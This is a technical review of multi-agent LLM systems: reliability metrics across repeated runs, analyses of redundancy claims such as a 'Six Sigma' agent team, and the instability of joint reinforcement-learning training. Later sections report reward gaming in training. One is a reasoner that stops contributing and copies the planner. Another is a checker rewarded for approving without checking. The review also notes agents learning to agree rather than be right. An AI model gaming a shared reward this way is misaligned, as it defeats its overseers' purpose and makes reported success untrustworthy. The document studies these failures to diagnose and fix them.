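These comparisons used older or smaller models than the ones people use now. Dylan and colleagues published in September 2026 but used a model with only 7 billion parameters, and *Do More Agents Help?* used GPT-4.1. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are about a year old.

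Most of the more recent experiments did not equalize resources. In its search for software flaws, for example, Anthropic gave the coordinated team about four times as many tokens as the independent agents. In the May rerun of CooperBench, a team with a lead agent succeeded on 61% of tasks and a single agent on 56%. The 45% threshold predicts no gain in this case, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

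Better models could make teams either more or less useful relative to a single agent. They leave less room for improvement on any given task, which favours a single agent. But they also take on jobs long enough to fill their context many times, and under Tran and Kiela's theory, a team can do better on such jobs if a single agent starts to lose track of what it has read.

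## Measuring reliability and not only average accuracy

Comparisons between teams and single agents mostly report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a system fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose a system attempts each task eight times and is right 90% of the time. If it fails at random, it succeeds in all eight runs on 43% of tasks (0.9⁸). If it always fails on the same tenth of tasks, it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of them. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one run per task, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes researchers for too often basing their averages on a single run.

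### Success at least once and success every time

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, then

success in at least one of *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

success in all *k* runs = *p*^*k*.

Researchers use pass@*k* for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds and pass^*k* for the probability that all *k* succeed, and average each over tasks. Pass@*k* matters when somebody can recognise a good result and discard the others, whereas pass^*k* matters to a user who has to rely on whatever comes back.

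Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Suppose six of eight runs succeed. Cubing the success rate of 0.75 gives a 42% chance that three new runs all succeed, but this method overestimates on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) sets out an unbiased alternative that counts sets of runs. Of the 56 possible sets of three runs from the eight, 20 contain only successes, so the estimate is 36%.

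In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven recent models on 45 auditing tasks, eight times each. A run passed only if it met every criterion the grader checked.

| Model | Average | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 58% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
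| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 look identical in the first two columns, but GLM-5.2 had seven tasks that it passed every time and Kimi K3 had none. The best model's failures were also far from random. If Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only 5% of them. (Most models ran at medium reasoning effort. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's average rose to 71%.)

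A stronger model sometimes helps mainly by succeeding more consistently. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two models three times each on finding the root causes of faults. With the stronger model, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in only some runs fell from about a third to 7–8%. With the weaker model, one coding agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same cases, so a single run could easily have reversed its ranking against another method.

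### Becoming more consistent without becoming more correct

Voting removes failures that occur at random and leaves those that recur. The table shows three agents before and after a vote over five of each agent's own answers, assuming independent runs of the same task and two possible answers per task.

| Agent's chance of success | Average alone | All eight alone | Average with voting | All eight with voting |
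|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | 99% | 93% |
| 100% on nine tenths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% on half the tasks, 20% on the other half | 50% | 8% | 50% | 31% |

In the last row, voting nearly quadruples the share of tasks that the agent completes eight times in a row, but average accuracy stays at 50% because the agent now succeeds more often on the easy half of the tasks and fails more often on the hard half. A multi-agent team that is reported to be consistent may likewise be no more accurate on average.

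Training can raise a model's average accuracy mostly by making it more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) used a benchmark of 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task, to compare a Qwen model before and after further training. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 runs barely changed.

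### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success covers only part of reliability. The four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues distinguish contain twelve measures in all.

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes in the environment and rewording of the request |
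| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the harm is when it does |

An agent can score well on one of the first two predictability measures and badly on the other. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The combined measure, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure).

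Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They report safety separately, because an average over mostly harmless runs could hide a rare catastrophe.

The tests covered 15 models released over about two years, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. They handled faulty tools well, but many still had trouble when a request was reworded. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but on the assistant tasks they were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

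Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score can fall as an agent becomes more accurate, although they describe their consistency measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that improves from 20% to 50% on every task drops from 0.36 to 0. On the auditing results, the score would be about 0.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.7 for Opus 5.5, because Gemini failed more consistently. The score's dependence on accuracy may partly explain why smaller models often matched larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

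They leave the extension to teams for future work. Their open questions include when agents amplify or dampen each other's errors, how to combine outputs when agents fail together, and how to trace a team's failure to one member. They also note that extending jury theorems to chains, orchestrators and debates would require new theory.

### Calculating a team's failure rate from its parts

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, partly because nobody can list in advance what users will ask. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower job, which is easier to specify. Agents read a web page about a chemical and list its official hazard codes. Three agents, each built on a different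 model, read the same page, and their combined answer consists of the codes that at least two of them found.

Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the inputs into groups of similar difficulty and estimate how common each group is in use. A short usage log should give a range. If 20 of 100 logged requests belong to a group, and we allow for two more requests of unknown type, its share is between 20/102 and 22/102. In the case study, the researchers simply assumed that 20% of chemicals have one hazard code and 80% have several.
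2. Test each agent on each group and calculate a range for its failure rate. The range comes from combining the test results with many different prior assumptions, so it shows how much those assumptions matter.
3. Enter the ranges into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which failures lead to which others, with a probability for each. Here the team fails if at least two agents fail.
4. Add the chance that the combining rule itself breaks. If that chance is *v* and at least two agents fail with probability *F*, the team fails with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*F*. More agents can reduce *F* but can never bring the total below *v*.
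5. Weight the results by the mix of inputs.

For chemicals with several codes, the low ends of the ranges for the three agents' failure rates were 0.03%, 10.2% and 42.3%. At these rates, two or more agents would fail together 4.3% of the time, nearly always the two weaker ones. A 0.1% chance that the combining rule fails raises this to 4.4%. Including the easier chemicals lowers it to 3.6%, the low end of the team's range.

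| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.1–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents, but GPT-5-mini alone would have avoided all 37. The vote's only failure came from the combining rule. A call to Gemini was lost, which left two agents, and when one of them missed a code, the code had no majority. If the combining rule failed 5% of the time, the team would fail 8.3% to 10.8% of the time, hardly better than Gemini alone.

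Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes a reliability claim more defensible but doesn't automatically make the system more reliable. The results support the second point, at least by providing a counterexample. The first point is less convincing, because the same method gives an equally traceable range for GPT-5-mini alone. Separate evidence about agents, inputs and the combining rule makes the claim defensible, and this doesn't require a team of agents.

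The ranges are also too narrow, because the study covers only nine chemicals and ten runs on one chemical are not ten separate tests. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the ranges widened to 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote. These overlap too much to say whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for redundancy. It reports that a team of language-model agents, each wrong 5% of the time, meets the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small actions, has five agents do each action, and adds more agents, up to 13, when the votes are divided.

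The 3.4 appears to be a calculation and not a count of errors. An appendix states that the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's theorem, and the paper doesn't give a number of tested actions. Even a perfect record would need to cover nearly 900,000 actions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.4 per million. (The formula actually gives about 1 per million for 13 independent agents. The 3.4 is the standard's own limit.)

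Patel and colleagues measured an error correlation of about 0.08 between different model families, much lower than most of the correlations that other researchers have found. They also prove a bound for correlated errors:

team's error rate ≤ (1 − *r*) × error rate if independent + *r* × one agent's error rate.

With *r* = 0.08, this is 0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05, or about 4,000 errors per million. The bound assumes an extreme pattern in which agents either all fail together or fail independently. If the difficulty of actions varies smoothly instead (a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), I get about 1,900 per million. Either rate would be much lower than one agent's 50,000 per million, but still hundreds of times higher than the claimed rate.

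The paper nevertheless states that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra error, because the formula it uses gives 1 minus the tolerable correlation. Solving the bound correctly for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

A system that adds agents only when votes are divided will also accept a wrong answer without consulting more agents if four or five of the first five give that answer. Even if the agents' errors are independent, at least four of the five are wrong about 30 times per million, so the system can meet the standard only if their wrong answers usually differ.

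### Long tasks

Patel and colleagues are right that small error rates add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

A vote by five agents at every step would raise success on the 20-step task to 99.98% if errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.3 and the extreme pattern above, success would reach only 94%. Teams also add handoffs between agents, and ten handoffs that each preserve the necessary information 99.5% of the time would cut the original 82% success rate to 78%.

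These figures assume that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs an error. If failures concentrate on a few hard tasks, more tasks will finish than multiplying per-step accuracies would imply. An agent that notices a failed step and redoes it can also do much better. Estimating reliability from per-step accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for running the whole task repeatedly.

### What a comparison should report

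Repeated runs show how an agent varies, but they don't replace additional tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score as

(variance of success rates between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)/*M*,

for *M* tasks with *N* runs each. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 2,000 runs to spend, 20 tasks run 100 times each give a standard error of 6.5 points, while 100 tasks run 20 times each give 3.0. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs, treating every run as a separate task made the standard error look like 2.5 points when it was 7.3.

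Comparing two systems on the same tasks removes much of this uncertainty, because both face the same hard ones. On the banking tasks in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, the trained model led by 14.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points when they compared results task by task. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given a standard error of about 4.5 points. The task-by-task results also showed that performance fell on 28 of the 104 tasks, which can't be seen from the average.

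*CodeTeam* (2026), which describes a team that writes software, is a good example of how to report results. It gives results from five runs per task and tests differences on the same tasks. When the 95% interval for a difference includes zero, it treats the result as inconclusive rather than as proof of equality.

At a minimum, a comparison between a team and a single agent should include:

- the number of tasks and runs, the average score, and the shares of tasks solved at least once and every time, with the number of runs stated;
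- the score of the best member alone and of a vote over its repeated answers, at equal compute;
- an interval for the difference, calculated task by task, and the number of tasks on which the team did better and worse;
- separate results for each type of input, with the mix expected in use;
- results with reworded requests, broken tools, a faulty member and a missing vote;
- the severity of the failures, including any that broke a rule on the way to a correct answer.

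## How agents are trained together and why the training is unstable

When tests show that a team fails, its developer can rewrite the agents' instructions by hand or train the agents together. Joint training is harder to keep stable than training one agent, because what each agent learns depends on what the others do.

### Learning from scored attempts

Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task several times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but it must sometimes succeed on its own.

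A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries a question eight times. Two attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. The software then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failed ones, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, so that one lucky attempt doesn't change the model too much.

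If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports this problem in small models playing cooperative video games. When the models had to choose single moves such as "turn left", the teams always scored zero, so the models didn't learn. When they instead chose from a list of feasible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and a program worked out the moves, the teams sometimes scored and the models learned to play.

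### One training step for a solver and a checker

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained a team of a solver and a checker on maths problems. One training step goes like this:

1. The software takes 32 problems and has the team attempt each of them eight times.
2. In each attempt, the solver writes a solution and the checker reviews it. If the checker rejects it, the solver tries again, for at most two rounds.
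3. A program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The software calculates the advantage of each attempt within its group of eight, and assigns that advantage to every message in the attempt, whichever agent wrote it.
5. The software updates the weights.

The last step depends on whether the agents share weights. If they do, the solver and the checker are one model with two sets of instructions, and every message changes that model. If they have separate weights, each model learns only from its own agent's messages.

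Giving each agent its own weights need not make training much slower. Feng and colleagues load a model onto the processors only while its agent is working. Training three separate 7-billion-parameter models this way took about 26 hours on eight processors, compared with 25 hours for one shared model.

Sharing weights seems to work when the agents have different instructions. In the maths experiments, the shared version did better with a larger model (62.3% against 60.7%) and worse with a smaller one (59.0% against 61.1%). Mao and Perrault found a much bigger difference in a game where seven agents collect apples, which grow only if some of the agents clean a river. All seven agents get the same instructions, which don't specify who should clean. The team collected an average of 93 apples when each agent had its own small set of additional weights, and 0.1 when all seven shared one set.

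With shared weights, an update that makes one agent more likely to clean makes all of them more likely to clean. The team with shared weights collected about 55 apples in a few rounds of training but soon fell back, so it found a division of labour but could not maintain it. In another game, where every agent can do the same thing, the team with shared weights did almost as well as the one with separate weights (90 apples against 96). Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

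### Partners that keep changing

In joint training, each agent's learning problem changes whenever its partners change, which is called non-stationarity. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected reward can change even when the agent and the task stay the same. For example, a checker may learn to reject most solutions while the solver is weak. If it still does this once the solver improves, it will mostly reject correct answers.

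A simple matching game shows how this can stop agents from ever learning to cooperate. Two agents each choose red or blue, and both get a reward if they choose the same colour. One starts with red and the other with blue. Each then switches to the colour its partner just chose, so the first now has blue and the second has red. If both keep switching this way, they never match. If only one of them had switched, they would have matched at once.

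*Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agents overcorrect. Three agents measure the same quantity with some error. Each multiplies its measurement by a factor to get an estimate, and the team reports the average of the three estimates. The best factor for all three is 0.86. If they all start at zero, each agent's best choice is 2 as long as the other two stay at zero, so all three choose 2 and the team overshoots. Each agent then corrects for the whole overshoot, and all three factors go to −0.67, then 2.89, then −1.85, moving further from 0.86 each time. If the agents take turns adjusting their factors, the factors settle at 0.86.

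Simultaneous training usually works better than these examples suggest, because agents in real training take small steps instead of jumping straight to their best reply. If the two agents in the matching game shift their preferences only slightly with each update, both become nearly indifferent between the colours, and a chance difference then pushes both towards the same one. When all agents have the same reward, small simultaneous steps are equivalent to training one larger model. Non-stationarity causes problems mainly when updates are large, or when an agent learns from attempts made before its partners changed.

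Nekoei and colleagues prove that when agents take turns learning, they reach a point where no agent can improve the team's result by changing alone, provided that each agent finds its best reply on its turn. That point may not be the best one for the team. If matching on blue gave twice the reward of matching on red, two agents that had settled on red would stay there, because either would lose its reward by switching alone.

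### One reward for many messages

The second source of instability is credit assignment, which means working out how much each message contributed to the result. The solver and the checker get one reward for up to four messages, and some of those messages get credit or blame they don't deserve.

| What happened | Reward | Message with the wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| The solver was right, the checker rejected the solution, and the second solution was wrong | 0 | The solver's first solution |
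| The solver was wrong, the checker rejected the solution, and the second solution was right | 1 | The solver's first solution |
| The solver was right, and the checker approved the solution without checking it | 1 | The checker's review |

These mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, since good messages lead to success more often than bad ones. But larger teams need more attempts. If the reward is the sum of independent, equally variable contributions from *n* agents, each agent accounts for only 1/*n* of the variation. Measuring the effect of its messages then takes about *n* times as many attempts as it would for a single agent, for the same precision. The third case in the table also shows that an agent can be rewarded without doing its job, which may teach it to stop contributing.

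A single agent that takes many steps has the same problem. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the copy lacked documents needed to answer them. The agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. On 866 of them it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the training rewarded whatever searches happened to come before a correct guess.

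One way to estimate a message's effect is to replace it and rerun the attempt from that point. Suppose a checker rejected a correct solution. We can rerun the attempt four times with the rejection and four times with an approval in its place. If the team succeeds once after the rejection and all four times after the approval, the rejection lowered its success rate by about 75 percentage points.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this for teams in which everything an agent reads is in the written record, so a rerun can start from any message. Their ranking of alternative messages based on four reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful ranking based on sixteen. Two of the careful rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the limit. A model they trained to predict the value of messages reached only 0.29. Reruns take more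 compute as the number of messages and the length of the record grow, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), so the method is most practical for small teams.

Another option is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what an agent adds to every possible combination of the other members. Calculating it exactly requires a result for every possible subteam, including the empty one, so three agents require 8 results and ten require 1,024. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this as too much computation for most language-model training and uses less demanding comparisons, which can often be drawn from attempts the team has already made. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model reads the whole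 record and judges each agent's contribution. This takes little computation, but the judging model's errors carry over into the training.

Scoring each step doesn't always produce better agents than giving one final reward. Zhao and colleagues compared a final reward with three methods that score individual steps. The final reward alone gave the highest average accuracy in three of five setups. One of the other methods rewards each search for raising the model's own estimate of the probability of the correct answer. It nearly matched the final reward with one model (49.1% against 49.5%) but did much worse with another (29.7% against 45.5%), probably because the second model's estimates were poor. The study tested single agents, but a team that uses an unreliable signal to divide credit should have the same problem.

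### Agents with different reward distributions

The third source of instability is the scale of the updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation so that the mean squared advantage over a group of attempts is 1, which keeps updates at a similar size from question to question. In a team, this holds across all the attempts, but not across the attempts in which a particular agent takes part.

Suppose a team attempts a question 200 times and succeeds 190 times. The mean reward *m* is 0.95 and the variance *s*² is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The team calls in a specialist only when an attempt is going badly, which happens ten times, and three of those attempts succeed. Over those ten attempts, the specialist's mean reward *m*ₖ is 0.3 and its variance *s*ₖ² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

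To find the specialist's mean squared advantage, we split the distance between a reward *R* and the team's mean into two parts:

*R* − *m* = (*R* − *m*ₖ) + (*m*ₖ − *m*).

We then square this and average it over the specialist's ten attempts. The first part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears, and what remains is *s*ₖ² + (*m*ₖ − *m*)². Dividing by the team's variance gives

mean squared advantage = (*s*ₖ² + (*m*ₖ − *m*)²)/*s*².

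Here that is (0.21 + 0.4225)/0.0475, or about 13 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues prove that an agent's mean squared gradient, which measures how strongly the training pushes on its weights, grows by the same factor, apart from a correction they found to be small. The typical push on the specialist is therefore about √13, or 3.6, times too strong.

Measured against the team's mean, the specialist's advantage is only 0.23 for a success but −4.4 for a failure. Training therefore mostly penalizes the specialist, even though the specialist rescued three out of ten attempts that were going badly.

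Feng and colleagues address this by comparing each agent only with itself, using *m*ₖ and *s*ₖ in place of *m* and *s*. The mean squared advantage is then 1 for every agent. In the example, a success now counts for 1.5 and a failure for −0.65.

They tested this on the maths team and on a team of three that answers questions by searching. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

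| Task and model | Weights | Team's mean and deviation | Each agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
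| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The remedy helped in all eight cases, which is good evidence that it works. The reported gains of 5.6% for maths and 15.2% for search are relative, however, and equal 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the last row. In that run, the search agent's normally small gradient jumped above 80 and then became undefined, and the team stopped calling the search agent. The average gain in the other three search runs was 1.8 points.

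On the run that failed, using each agent's own mean with the team's standard deviation raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1. Using the team's mean with each agent's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9, close to the 43.8 reached when both were the agent's own.

Mismatched scales probably can't explain the whole failure. In a group of *N* attempts, a squared advantage is at most *N* − 1. Feng and colleagues used groups of five for the search tasks, so by their formula the mismatch could at most double the size of a typical update. The factor of 13 in the example is possible only because the group is so large. A gradient of 80 is more likely to come from damage that built up over many updates. Feng and colleagues also say that their remedy doesn't remove other causes of instability, including credit assignment.

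### How one agent's bad instructions spoil another's training

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, studied a two-agent team in which one agent's output shapes everything the other experiences. The Engineer writes a program that tracks a task and gives guidance along the way. The Solver does household tasks in a text-based world with the program's guidance. Both agents get the same reward.

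The researchers first trained the two agents in long alternating phases. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and finally 31.5%. To find out which agent caused the decline, they tested one saved program with the versions of the Solver from before and after the steepest fall.

| Solver | Without the program | With the program | Effect of the program |
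|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |

Success with the program fell by 47.5 points. The Solver's success when working alone fell by 34.5 points, and the other 13 points were lost because the same program now reduced success by more than before.

One of the tasks was to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The later Solver finished in 14 turns without the program, but ran out of time after 50 turns with it. The program looked up the Solver's last action under the wrong name, so it never registered that the sponge was clean and kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver had completed the task with the same faulty program.

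An error like this does lasting harm if it happens during training. The Solver then spends most of its attempts walking back and forth on bad advice, and the software updates its weights from those attempts. A weaker Solver gives the Engineer poorer evidence about which programs work. Wu and colleagues present this loop as a risk that fits their results, not as a proven cause. A Solver that they trained without any such program reached 89.5%, which lends the explanation some support because it shows that training the Solver doesn't by itself lead to collapse.

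They then trained both agents from the same attempts in short rounds. Instead of comparing a group of attempts, they used one attempt per task and gave each agent a critic, a model that predicts the reward. The advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. They also added four remedies:

- **Telling the critics about the conditions.** Each critic gets a short description of the task, the training version and the circumstances of the attempt, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the partner for a change in its own agent.
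- **Separate scales.** The software normalises the critics' targets separately for each agent, much as Feng and colleagues do with advantages.
- **Reweighting old attempts.** An attempt counts for more if the partner's current version is likely to act as it did then, and for less if it isn't. The weight stays between 0.5 and 2.
- **Unequal updates.** After every two rounds that train both agents, one round trains only the Solver, which gives it time to adapt to the Engineer's latest programs.

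| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Both agents, no remedies | 88.5% |
| With separate scales | 91.5% |
| With reweighting | 92.0% |
| With unequal updates | 92.0% |
| With informed critics | 92.5% |
| With all four | 97.0% |

The rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test tasks. With so few tasks, a gain of three or four points from one remedy could be chance, and the ranking of the four remedies is weak evidence of which works best. The 8.5-point gain from all four together is much more convincing.

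Without the remedies, training both agents was no better than training only the Solver. The agents reached 90.5% when the Engineer kept writing new programs but its weights stayed fixed. Training the Engineer improved results only after the researchers coordinated its updates with the Solver's.

### Updating agents together, in turn or at different speeds

The length of the phases probably affects how well alternating works, because in a long phase an agent adapts closely to a partner that is about to change. Wu and colleagues' failed run therefore may not mean that alternating is a bad idea in general.

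Li, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *EviDARL*, had more success with alternating. One of their agents writes a program that extracts the relevant facts from several tables, and the other answers a question from those facts. They train the answering agent first because its success determines the extracting agent's reward, and a weak answering agent would give good extracts low rewards. This training raised the share of exactly correct answers on one benchmark from 57.3% to 67.8%. The answering agent can also go back to the full tables if the extract looks insufficient, so a bad extract does less harm than a program that misdirects the Solver for fifty turns. Li and colleagues warn that alternating doesn't guarantee that the agents will stabilize, and they don't compare it with simultaneous updates in their main results.

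Taking turns removes non-stationarity only if each agent learns from fresh attempts. To save computation, a developer might record one batch of attempts and use it to update every agent in turn. The second agent then learns from attempts by a partner that has since changed, the third from attempts by two such partners, and so on. If each outdated partner an agent learns from counts as one mismatch, a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mismatches, or 3 for three agents and 28 for eight.

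In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the possible loss grows with the square of the team's size when attempts are reused, but only in proportion to the team's size when attempts are fresh. They therefore collect new attempts after each agent's update and limit how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. With eight small agents, accuracy on 500 competition maths problems was 87.9% with this method and 58.7% with reused attempts. With three larger agents, accuracy on a harder competition was 88.1% with the method and 71.1% with reused attempts.

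When Xie and colleagues kept collecting fresh attempts but removed the limit on changes, accuracy on the harder competition was 68.3%, lower than with reused attempts. This fits the idea that large updates are a main cause of the instability. Collecting fresh attempts only after every second update gave 79.3%. The full method used 11% more tokens than the version with reused attempts and took 12% longer per update. The method assumes that one agent acts at a time, so the proof doesn't cover teams whose members work in parallel.

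A compromise is to let all agents learn at once but at different speeds. Nekoei and colleagues have one agent learn fast while the others learn slowly, and the fast role passes from agent to agent. If the slow agents' speed were zero, the agents would be taking turns, and if all speeds were equal, they would be training simultaneously. Compared with simultaneous training, this method raised the average score on 12 cooperative games and simulations (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.53 to 0.60 with one learning algorithm and from 0.36 to 0.40 with another. It also did better than taking turns on most of the tasks where the researchers compared the two.

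The compromise adds two settings to tune, the second speed and the time between switches, so part of its advantage may come from having more combinations to choose from. To test this, the researchers gave each approach 50 tuning trials with one of the learning methods, and using different speeds still worked better on 7 of 10 tasks. These agents were small networks, not language models. The closest test with language models is Wu and colleagues' schedule of unequal updates, which produced a 3.5-point gain when added alone.

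To compare costs, suppose that three agents each need 100 updates and that each update uses 256 attempts.

| Schedule | Attempts needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All agents at once | 25,600 | Every agent's partners change at every update |
| In turn, with fresh attempts | 76,800 | Only one agent learns at a time |
| In turn, with reused attempts | 25,600 | Later agents learn from outdated partners |
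| All at once, at different speeds | 25,600 or more | Slow agents may need more updates, and there are more settings to tune |

The threefold increase in work from using fresh attempts is an upper estimate. The increase was much smaller for Xie and colleagues because their version with reused attempts collected nearly as many in total. None of these experiments compares all four schedules on the same team of language models with the same number of attempts, so the choice still depends on the team. Simultaneous updates in small steps take the least work to try first. Taking turns makes more sense when one agent's output determines most of another's input, provided the turns are short and the attempts are fresh.

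## What jointly trained agents learn wrongly and whether joint training pays

A training run can be stable without making the team more reliable. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so agents can earn it in ways that defeat the purpose of having a team. One agent may stop contributing. The agents may also become too alike to correct each other, learn to agree instead of being right, or develop habits that work only with their training partners.

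### One agent does all the work

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a method for training a planner and a reasoner on maths problems. The planner breaks a problem into steps and comments on progress, the reasoner does the calculations, and the two alternate. Both are the same model with different instructions, and every message gets the same credit for the final answer. After training, the reasoner often wrote nothing or repeated the planner's message, so the planner solved the problems almost alone.

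A shared reward encourages the reasoner to copy the planner. If the planner's message already contains the solution, copying it earns the full reward, and any change could make a right answer wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides the update for each message by the number of turns in the attempt. A message in a two-turn attempt therefore counts three times as much as one in a six-turn attempt, and attempts with a lazy reasoner tend to be short. This can't be the whole explanation, because the division increases both the reward per message for short successes and the penalty per message for short failures, although the paper states the opposite about failures. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. The division still seems to do some harm. When the researchers put it back into their improved method,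 accuracy fell by 1.6 and 4.5 points on the two larger of four tests.

One way to detect a lazy agent is to stop the model from reading one message and measure how much this changes the probabilities of the words in the next. If they hardly change, the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on 500 competition problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it, and an instruction not to give trivial replies raised it only to 75.6%. These differences amount to a few problems, so the loss of influence is much clearer evidence of laziness than the change in accuracy.

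Their remedy drops the division by the number of turns and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. The bonus is averaged over similar messages from other attempts so that it depends less on exact phrasing. The remedy also lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start over, and rewards this if deleting that work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. The influence bonus is safe only alongside a reward for correct answers, because a persuasive but wrong message would also earn it.

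| Average over seven maths tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
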